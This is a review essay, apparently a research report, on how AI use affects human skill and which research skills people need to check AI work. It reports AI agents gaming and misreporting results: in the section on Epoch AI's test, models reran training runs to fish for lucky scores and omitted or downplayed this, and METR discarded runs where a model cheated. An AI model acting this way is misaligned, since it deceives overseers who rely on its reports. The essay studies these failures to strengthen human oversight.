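On the other view, which could be called engaged use, effort matters, but people can make that effort while using AI. They can write their own solution before they see the AI's (attempt-first use), ask it only for pointers (hint-only use), or have it explain whatever it produces. If this is enough, a profession can keep its AI tools and change how it uses them, which would be much less of a burden than banning AI one day a week.

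Researchers can test this by having some people practise with AI and others without it, then examining everyone without AI. If people who use AI in an engaged way, such as by asking it for explanations, do as well as those who practised without it, the case for AI-free time is weaker. But most researchers have randomly assigned only who had AI, then sorted the users by how they chose to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more able or more motivated from the start.

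### Programmers learning a new library

Some of the most detailed evidence for engaged use comes from the Anthropic trial of 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The participants wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, with instructions and web search. Half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution.

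The programmers who used AI did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. They were worse at finding errors in the quiz afterwards, probably because they had met fewer errors during the tasks. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

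| How they used the AI | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
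| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 programmers in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% for those without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. This is what the engaged-use view predicts, but the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, and someone who already half understands a library will find it easier to ask good questions about it.

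Programmers who typed out the AI's code scored no better than those who pasted it, so requiring researchers to type their code themselves would probably achieve little if the AI still worked out the solution.

The chatbot in this trial is also outdated by late 2026, because users had to ask it questions and move the answers into their own files. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need less human participation, to harm learning more, but they did not test any.

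### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three trials of about 15 minutes each. Some practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without it. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

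| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions trial is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed weak participants from the group without AI, but weak participants with AI could stay in by copying its answers. In the second, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers based exclusions on that test. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

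How people used the AI also mattered. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost exactly the same share as people who never had AI.

Readers should be cautious about that comparison because people who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Both groups had practised alone, so the difference probably comes from the kind of person who chooses to ignore an available AI. The people who asked the AI for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested, although the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start.

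Ten minutes with a chatbot cannot erase arithmetic that adults learned at school. Participants who lost access to the AI may have done worse because they had missed a warm-up or because they no longer wanted to try. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, favours the second explanation, because participants earned about three dollars however hard they worked and had little reason to start thinking once the AI was gone. The people who never had AI received the same flat pay, so pay alone does not explain the gap between the groups. But it does suggest that some of the gap was lost willingness, which might return by the next morning. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know how long the effect lasts.

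### A tutor that withholds the answer

A school experiment avoids self-selection because the researchers decided which pupils could get answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others with a version set up as a tutor. The tutor gave hints without directly revealing the answer, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

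During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam taken without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

This is the best evidence that changing how people use AI can prevent most of the harm. But Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, stresses that pupils who did much better in practice with the tutor showed no significant advantage in the exam. For someone trying to maintain a skill, doing no worse is good enough.

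Studying with AI can sometimes improve how well people do later without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 students studied an unfamiliar topic, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Because the students chose how to use AI, the trial shows that access helped on average, but not that asking for explanations caused the gains.

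Hints may also do harm. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a physics experiment in which AI-recommended hints lowered the strongest third of students' scores for self-regulated learning (how well they manage their own study) by 0.48 standard deviations. Recommended worked answers lowered them by 0.97. This may not hold up, because that third included only 41 students and there was no significant effect on the rest. It is still a plausible worry for researchers, who have to notice for themselves when something in an experiment needs a closer look.

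### Feedback, points and prices

A tool can also be designed to make people want fewer full answers while leaving them available. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request.

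After each practice problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points were not worth money.

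| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test results. Across the four groups with AI, people who received feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, and the rest solved about 60%. The evidence is thin because Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores just includes no effect. The points neither reduced requests for full answers nor improved test results. They made people consult the assistant less often, perhaps including for guidance that does no harm.

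Maier and colleagues found that AI without feedback or points did not significantly lower test scores, unlike in Liu's trials. They suggest that having to ask for an answer made people less likely to take one, since fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. If they are right, a small obstacle can prevent much of the harm. But their result doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) analysed 124 adults who solved logic puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could pay to have the position of one object revealed, at about 1.5 cents each time in one group and 2.7 cents in the other. Then everyone worked alone again.

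People paying the lower price asked for help 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 for those paying the higher price. They also improved less between the first round and the last, gaining 1.3 correct placements per minute, compared with 1.7 for those paying more and 2.0 for those with no AI. That ordering favours working without AI, but the comparisons Wu and colleagues made were significant only by a lenient standard. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the lower-price group was slower.

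The share of time that people spent working before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest tools that encourage a first attempt or delay their help. However, people chose for themselves when to ask for help, so persistence or interest could explain both the longer independent work and the improvement.

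### Chess players who knew better

The longest of these experiments lasted 12 weeks. Stefanos Poulidis, with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani from the school experiment, gave 216 chess-club members a training app. About half were 18 or younger, and all had trained for at least a year.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's page, describes an app that alerted every player when a position contained an important opportunity but did not reveal the move. If the player missed it, the app showed the best move and explained it. This design built attempt-first use into the tool. Half of the players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they liked.

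INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis, reports that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap remained in follow-up tests weeks later. Both groups had AI, so the result is not direct evidence against using it. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than players without access to the app, although those players were not randomly assigned.

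Players with the button used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, so some of their disadvantage may come from practising less. Stronger players overused the button as much as weaker ones. The button set back the most motivated players less than the others, but they still learned less than they would have without it.

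The players with the button also knew that using it could hold back their learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* quotes one as saying that using the option "won't win me games against humans later on". When asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of them picked no tips at all, the most popular answer.

In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. Both groups leaned on the AI even though the chess players recognised the harm, so telling people about the risk is unlikely to be enough by itself. Maier's feedback did seem to help, but that was over ten problems in a single sitting, whereas the chess players' reliance built up over three months.

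### What this means for voluntary rules

A laboratory that asks its staff to "use AI thoughtfully" relies on the self-control that the chess players lacked. Shen and Tamkin had trouble enforcing even a ban. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to recruit from a different platform and check screen recordings before they could trust the comparison. Paid participants have less reason to comply than researchers who care about their own skills, but the chess players also cared about theirs.

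Some learners would rather not have the option of seeing an AI's solution. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes a programming course whose AI assistant had an optional "See Solution" button. One student asked the designers not to "give us the option to be lazy".

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can finish a quick project now or build skill through a longer one. If resisting temptation takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it. In the model, AI can also increase skill in some circumstances. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why a sensible person might want a tool made unavailable to them.

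A rule is more likely to last if people don't have to decide whether to follow it in the middle of a hard problem. A coding tool could hold back its solution until the user has submitted a plan, or until a few minutes have passed. Hamsa Bastani proposes delays of about 30 seconds or a limited number of requests per session, though the chess experiment did not test either. A session with no AI is cruder, but the rule is easy to understand and colleagues can see whether people are following it. Enforcement matters more when people are competing, since someone who quietly breaks the rule will finish first.

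### Learning a skill and keeping one

All of these experiments lasted minutes or months, and they mostly involved people who were learning something or practising school mathematics. They are useful evidence about never-skilling but provide much less evidence about deskilling, because an engineer with 20 years of experience will not forget in an hour how to debug. The closest studies of experts are those of colonoscopy, and their results conflict.

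The results could mislead in either direction, because a routine that is enough to teach a beginner might be more than an expert needs, or too little to maintain an expert's skills. Experts know what good work looks like, so they may stay engaged with an AI's output more easily than beginners. But they also have less to gain from each explanation, and may stop reading closely because the output is usually right.

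Longer-term studies mostly suggest that AI that gives answers does lasting harm, but they too are about learners. *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* describes an experiment by André Barcaui that compared studying with and without ChatGPT, using a surprise test after 45 days. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* that students who had used ChatGPT remembered less.

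The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a much larger study that lacked random assignment. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. Students self-reported when they started using AI, and early adopters may have differed in other ways. But if the full effect does take two years to appear, short experiments could miss much of the damage.

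Tsipursky describes an encouraging study of 5,172 customer-support agents who used an AI that suggested replies to customers. The agents kept some of their productivity gains during AI outages, which suggests that they had learned from the suggestions.

Competitive programmers are a closer comparison for researchers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce limits on AI. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two major contests that prohibit AI. Yao suggests that these contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. If so, some highly skilled people can use AI heavily and keep improving, but entering an AI-free contest would not necessarily teach others to do the same.

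None of these experiments assigned experienced professionals to AI-free sessions, attempt-first use or unrestricted use and then compared their unaided skill a year later. Until one does, attempt-first use with an enforced delay looks like a reasonable everyday routine, because people still work on the problem themselves before using the tool. But it cannot replace sessions without AI, which would be the only way for experts to find out whether their skill was fading. In the puzzle experiment, people's performance with help overstated how well they would do alone, and experts who always have AI available would have the same difficulty judging their own skill.

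## Which research skills must people keep in order to check AI work?

Researchers who check AI work most need to stay good at framing questions, choosing controls and reading raw data. AI agents have made serious mistakes in these areas, and often only someone with these skills can reliably catch them. Researchers also need enough statistics and coding to see whether a result follows from the data, but they can safely forget syntax. This is a judgement based on experiments with people who monitored machines and on recent tests of AI agents as researchers, none of which directly measured which research skills make someone a good checker.

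### Does doing a task make people better at checking it?

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) had 18 people either steer an object on a display to follow a moving target or watch an automatic system steer it. When the researchers changed how the object responded to the controls, those steering detected the change faster and more accurately than those watching.

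People who had learned by steering were better at noticing changes when they later only watched, but learning by watching did not help people who later had to steer. If research works the same way, someone who has run experiments will be better at reviewing an AI's experiments, but reviewing will not teach a newcomer how to run them.

That is a large extrapolation from a steering task with 18 people. Some of the benefit may also have come from feeling the controls respond. *The Internal Model*, by Kessel and Wickens, describes a 16-person experiment designed to separate what people learn by feel from what they learn by sight. Researchers reading code or data get no such physical feedback, so hands-on experience may help them less.

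A short return to manual work can also help people who are already monitoring a machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions, keeping the aircraft on track and managing its fuel while watching an automated system that handled the engines. During the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing automation failures.

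In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly took it over. Once the automation was back on, both groups noticed significantly more failures than groups whose engine task stayed automated throughout.

These people had used the automation for only 40 minutes, which is too short to lose a skill, and the ten-minute manual period was too short to rebuild one. It more likely restored their attention or reminded them how the engines behaved. This fits the finding by Casner and colleagues that pilots whose minds wandered made more errors. The result suggests that researchers might check AI work better if they did some of the work themselves on the same day. It is much weaker evidence on whether a monthly practice day would help, because the experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period.

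Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people take over from automation rather than how they monitor it. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an early kind of decision-making software, which then failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide afterwards. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less of that grasp, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main problem was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), describes sharing a task between person and machine as a way to keep people involved, which is close to what the previous section called engaged use.

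Experiments comparing how well pilots detect problems in manual and automated flight have had mixed results. For software, the closest evidence is the Anthropic trial, in which programmers who learned the Trio library without AI later did better on questions about finding errors. Doing a task by hand therefore probably helps people check it. But these experiments do not show how much hands-on work an expert needs, or whether spending the same time on checking practice would help more.

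### What checkers of AI research have to catch

Some errors cannot be found by reading only the finished paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way to train AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, measured success against a recent method that people had devised and neither model had seen.

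GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of the model, in this case ones that scored well by chance. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its write-up.

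The researchers found this out by reading the transcripts of the models' work. They also needed basic statistics to understand why repeated runs are misleading, and knowledge of the field to recognise that both write-ups presented existing ideas as new. Newer models did not solve this problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised, but it did not mention where its method came from.

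In other cases, the faults were visible in the text, and the difficulty was judging how serious they were. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and extra money for computing.

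The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference paper, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including repairing computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests, often on hand-picked or artificial data, and drew conclusions that went well beyond the evidence. In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

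AI reviewers had already given the agents similar criticism, including that the failure of six hand-designed measures does not show that nothing would work. But the AI reviews mixed serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The human experts added to these reviews by recognising which faults were fatal to the paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, neither verdict was close, and repeating the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures.

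The two tests differed on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which its helper agents had made up or misrepresented results. Owen and Bye, however, found knowing exaggeration. A checker therefore cannot assume that an agent that was honest in one project will be honest in the next.

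In a larger test, *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers, which produced 135 papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge checked, among other things, whether the reported numbers matched the recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers that AI agents attribute to the wrong source, reports that only 21 papers passed every check of this kind. None of those 21 also passed every check on completeness and scientific quality.

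This is a strict standard, because a paper with one wrong number fails. The best agents did much better than the rest. GPT-6 Astra passed all the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on four. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers.

Even measuring an AI's ability may depend on someone looking at what it did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task must take a person before GPT-5.6 Sol completes it only half of the time. METR (2026) discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which would have counted as successes if nobody had identified the cheating. This left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

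### Supervising AI with a fading skill

People who work at AI companies have noticed the problem. In December 2025, Anthropic published *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a study of its own staff that combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and records of how people used its coding tool. Staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work and that the rest needed supervision.

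Anthropic used the term "paradox of supervision" for the worry that people need coding skills to supervise Claude well but may lose those skills by letting Claude do the coding. Some staff feared for their deeper technical skills, while others thought the skills they were losing were no longer needed.

The study recorded what people said and did not test their skill, so it cannot show that anyone had become a worse supervisor. Employees of an AI company may also be unusually optimistic about its product or unusually alert to its faults. But the study does show that people who do this work every day, and not only outside critics, have this worry.

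People may also find it hard to tell when their checking has become inadequate. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. In the last survey, 95% solved the easiest of four mathematical problems correctly, but only 48% solved the hardest. On the hardest problem, people's confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI caused the overconfidence. But whatever the cause, people this overconfident will not ask for a second opinion often enough.

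### Three questions for sorting skills

Margondai and colleagues argue that people should concentrate on specifying, verifying and overseeing AI work, although they find little sign of this shift in data on jobs. "Verifying" covers many different skills, though, and practising all of them would take up much of the time that AI saves. A research group can sort them with three questions:

1. Does catching a serious error depend on this skill?
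2. Does the skill fade if people stop using it?
3. Is there an independent check, such as a formal proof or a replication, that would catch the error anyway?

People should practise a skill if it fades without use, if serious errors would get through without it, and if no independent check would catch those errors. If there is a good check, running it usually makes more sense than maintaining the skill. People who use the skill every day do not need to set aside time to practise it.

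Independent checks are less common than they seem. A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem is about the right thing. For example, a proof that a system never produces a forbidden output provides little safety if the definition of "forbidden" leaves out the dangerous outputs.

Replication can also miss errors. In Kirgis's experiments, the agent supplied a script that reproduced all the results in its paper, but the paper's experiments were still badly designed. Rerunning the same code also repeats any bug in it. A replication is much more independent if someone writes new code from a description of the experiment, preferably using different data.

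The table applies the three questions to eight research skills. Its column on fading relies on the older evidence that mental skills fade faster than manual ones.

| Skill | Needed to catch serious errors? | Fades without use? | Independent check? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing hypotheses | Yes, or a sound experiment may answer the wrong question | Probably | Rarely | Practise |
| Choosing controls | Yes, or the result may have another cause | Probably | Sometimes, through a redesigned replication | Practise |
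| Reading raw transcripts and data | Yes, because write-ups can leave out cheating | Probably, and each new model behaves differently | Partial, since AI monitors can flag some cases | Practise |
| Statistics | Yes, or chance may look like a discovery | Probably | Partial, through a separate analysis of the raw data | Practise judgement, leave calculation to software |
| Reading code | Yes, because the code may not do what the paper describes | Probably slowly, if people still review code | Partial, through tests or a fresh implementation | Practise on the parts that decide the result |
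| Debugging | Yes, for bugs that do not stop the program | Probably | Partial, through tests | Practise on silent bugs |
| Writing code from scratch | Indirectly, by helping people read and debug | Probably | Often, through tests | Practise occasionally |
| Recalling syntax | Almost never | Yes | Yes, the computer rejects most mistakes | Let it go |

Framing the research question comes first because correct work at every later stage may not fix an error in it. Suppose an AI agent designs a test of whether a model deceives its users, but the test counts only false statements. A model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements would pass. The code, data and statistics could all be correct, so to find the error, a reviewer would have to ask what deception means and whether the test measures it.

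Researchers need controls to interpret a result. If a model refuses more harmful requests after safety training, they also need to test it on harmless requests, because it may have started to refuse everything. In the personas project described by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget after an AI reviewer rejected its first draft, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. An AI reviewer had pushed the agent towards stronger experiments, so AI can also be a source of good controls. But a person who could not have thought of that comparison might have accepted the first draft.

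Reading raw data means looking at what the model wrote or did, before software turns it into a score. It is slow and easy to skip, especially when an agent has already produced a clear summary. Researchers also need to know what normal behaviour looks like, which they learn by looking at many ordinary cases. This knowledge goes out of date when a new model arrives, even if they have forgotten nothing.

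The statistics that a checker needs are often simple. Suppose that a useless training method changes nothing, but that scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of σ. If an agent runs it n times and reports only the best score, the expected score is higher than the true average by:

c(n) × σ

For normally distributed scores, c is about 1.2 for five runs, 1.5 for ten and 1.9 for twenty. If σ is two percentage points, the best of ten useless runs will appear to improve the score by about three points. A checker doesn't need to remember these numbers, because a computer can calculate them, but does need to think of asking how many runs there were. Asking would have exposed the problem in both write-ups that Owen and Bye examined.

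Code matters most where it determines the result. An experiment may contain thousands of lines that load files and draw charts, and a few dozen that decide whether an answer counts as safe. If the scoring code cannot read very long answers and records them all as harmless, the program still finishes normally and the results look clean. To catch this bug, a researcher has to read the scoring code closely or compare some scores with the answers, and being able to write the whole program from memory would not help much.

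Writing code from scratch is the hardest skill to decide about. Kessel and Wickens's results suggest that people who have never done a task are worse at monitoring it, and the programmers who wrote Trio code themselves were better at finding errors. Some writing practice is therefore a reasonable precaution, especially for beginners, even though AI agents already write code well and tests catch many of their mistakes. Occasional practice may well be enough for an engineer with 20 years of experience, but there are no good data on this.

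Syntax is an easier case, because a researcher who has to look up how to sort a list in Python can still notice that the program is sorting the wrong list.

### What if AI is better at these skills too?

There would be much less reason to practise a skill if AI were better at it than any available person. This may already be true of choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

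AI may also be better at judging other people's ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested models on management research pitches of four quality levels. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance, but models trained on journals' publication decisions outperformed both them and human experts. AI may therefore be able to learn this kind of judgement from records of past decisions.

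Even finding errors may not remain a human strength. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI checkers detect errors in studies of government policy. About 18 months earlier, the best checkers found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found about five in six, and in July one found 99%. The cost also fell sharply. Hardly any human reviewer could match that, so Bainbridge's objection to having people approve a better machine's decisions fully applies.

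These results are strong enough to change what people should practise. A researcher who spends hours looking for routine statistical errors by hand is probably wasting time that an AI checker could save. But the results do not show that people can stop checking.

A model that is skilled at research may still be dishonest. In Epoch AI's test, both models understood that their reruns would inflate the results, and ran them anyway. A model with better judgement about experiments might do this less often, because it could succeed without it. It might also be better at producing a misleading result that nobody notices, a possibility that alignment researchers have to take especially seriously.

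It is also uncertain whether the skill measured in TasteVal extends to alignment. Comparing how efficiently people and models use computing requires tasks with measurable progress, and many safety questions have no such measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested predictions of which AI safety proposal experienced researchers would prefer in each of 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

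That gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Baig and colleagues let the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only their strong preferences, so the human figure is for relatively clear cases. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Opus 5.5 is newer and might have done better. Agreeing with experts is also not the same as being right, particularly in a young field where experts often disagree. The result is a reason to doubt that AI had overtaken people at this in August 2026, but it is weak evidence that people will stay ahead.

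Broader tests also show that the newest models still need supervision. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

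The best argument for keeping some human skill, though, is that people can catch errors that AI misses, even if they are worse at checking overall. Suppose a set of AI-written studies contains 1,000 errors and an AI checker finds 99% of them. A person who finds only 40% of errors could still catch four of the ten that remain, if which errors the person misses is unrelated to which ones the AI misses. In practice the remaining errors are probably harder than average, so the person might catch one or two. That would not justify the expense for most research, but it might in alignment, if one of those errors made a dangerous model look safe.

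A second AI can provide some of this independence, especially if a different company trained it. But models learn from much of the same material and may share blind spots. AI reviewers can also disagree. In Kirgis's experiments, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts when other tools were far more critical, and the agents gave its favorable reviews too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who examine the files behind a paper as well as the paper itself find more kinds of failure.

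The 99% figure is also limited because it comes from cases with a single error each, all of types that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had already classified. It does not measure how many false alarms the checker raises. A deceptive AI's errors would not come from a published list. People who rely on such a checker therefore need enough skill to test it on cases where they know the answer, and to investigate when it disagrees with another checker.

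### Does every researcher need every skill?

No researcher could stay in practice at every part of the work. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. People are likely losing practice at the tasks with high ratings, but the ratings don't show whether they still need those skills. A research group has to decide separately which skills it needs, and can then divide the practice among its members.

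Specialists make the most sense for skills that people need rarely and can wait for. A laboratory could assign difficult code reviews or unusual statistical analyses to a few people, as some hospitals do with rare open operations. Someone who audits experiments every week will also see far more errors than a researcher who audits them twice a year.

But specialists can only examine what someone brings to them. The researcher who runs the project has to notice a suspiciously high score or an odd transcript, and then decide to ask for help. Hümmer's participants were overconfident on the hardest problem, where they most needed help. It is therefore a bad idea to hand over reading raw data entirely. The same is true of framing the question, because a specialist who arrives at the end may find that the whole experiment measured the wrong thing.

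There may also be too few specialists to review AI work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed experts on that exact question, who spent days on the review. If a thorough review takes three days, one specialist working 240 days a year could complete 80. An agent that finishes a paper every six days could produce about 60 a year, so one specialist could keep up with one agent but not two, and a laboratory may run hundreds. Specialists would have to check a sample, or concentrate on results that affect whether a company releases a model.

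It would be sensible for every researcher to keep the ability to frame questions, choose controls and read raw data, along with enough statistics and code to follow how an experiment reaches its result. A few people could maintain deeper skills in debugging, statistics and building experiments from scratch. The laboratory should have more than one such person so that they can test one another and it can still check its work when someone leaves.

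Newcomers probably need broader hands-on experience than this, at least for their first few years. They do not yet know which skills they will specialise in, and they lack the background that lets senior researchers skip routine work. If Kessel and Wickens's finding holds for research, newcomers who only review AI output will not become specialists.

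## What would unassisted practice look like for alignment researchers?

Some alignment programmes and employers already make people work without AI, but mostly when deciding whom to admit or hire. The five formats below are proposals for maintaining skills after that point. They are based on evidence from pilots, programmers and others, not on trials with alignment researchers.

### Where AI is already off limits

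MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety. Its *Summer 2025* forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or work test allows it. MATS monitors for violations and may disqualify applicants for them.

Enforcing such a rule is hard. According to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, detection software flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of 2,104 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort. The true share may be lower because the software makes mistakes, especially with non-native speakers who use AI only to edit. The analysis also raises the option of a more explicit policy.

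Many of these applicants also took a test of research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. One later applicant, in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, describes proposing hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and deciding which follow-ups to do first. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test in the summer 2026 round. Mentors ranked 47% of those in the top tier as people they might take, compared with 12% of those in the bottom tier. The mentors may have seen the scores before choosing.

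MATS labelled 24 of the 393 "Cheated" for misusing AI. They averaged 64.2 on the test, against 64.4 for the top tier. Some of the 24 may have been strong applicants anyway, but a take-home test score alone can't show whether the applicant or an AI did the thinking.

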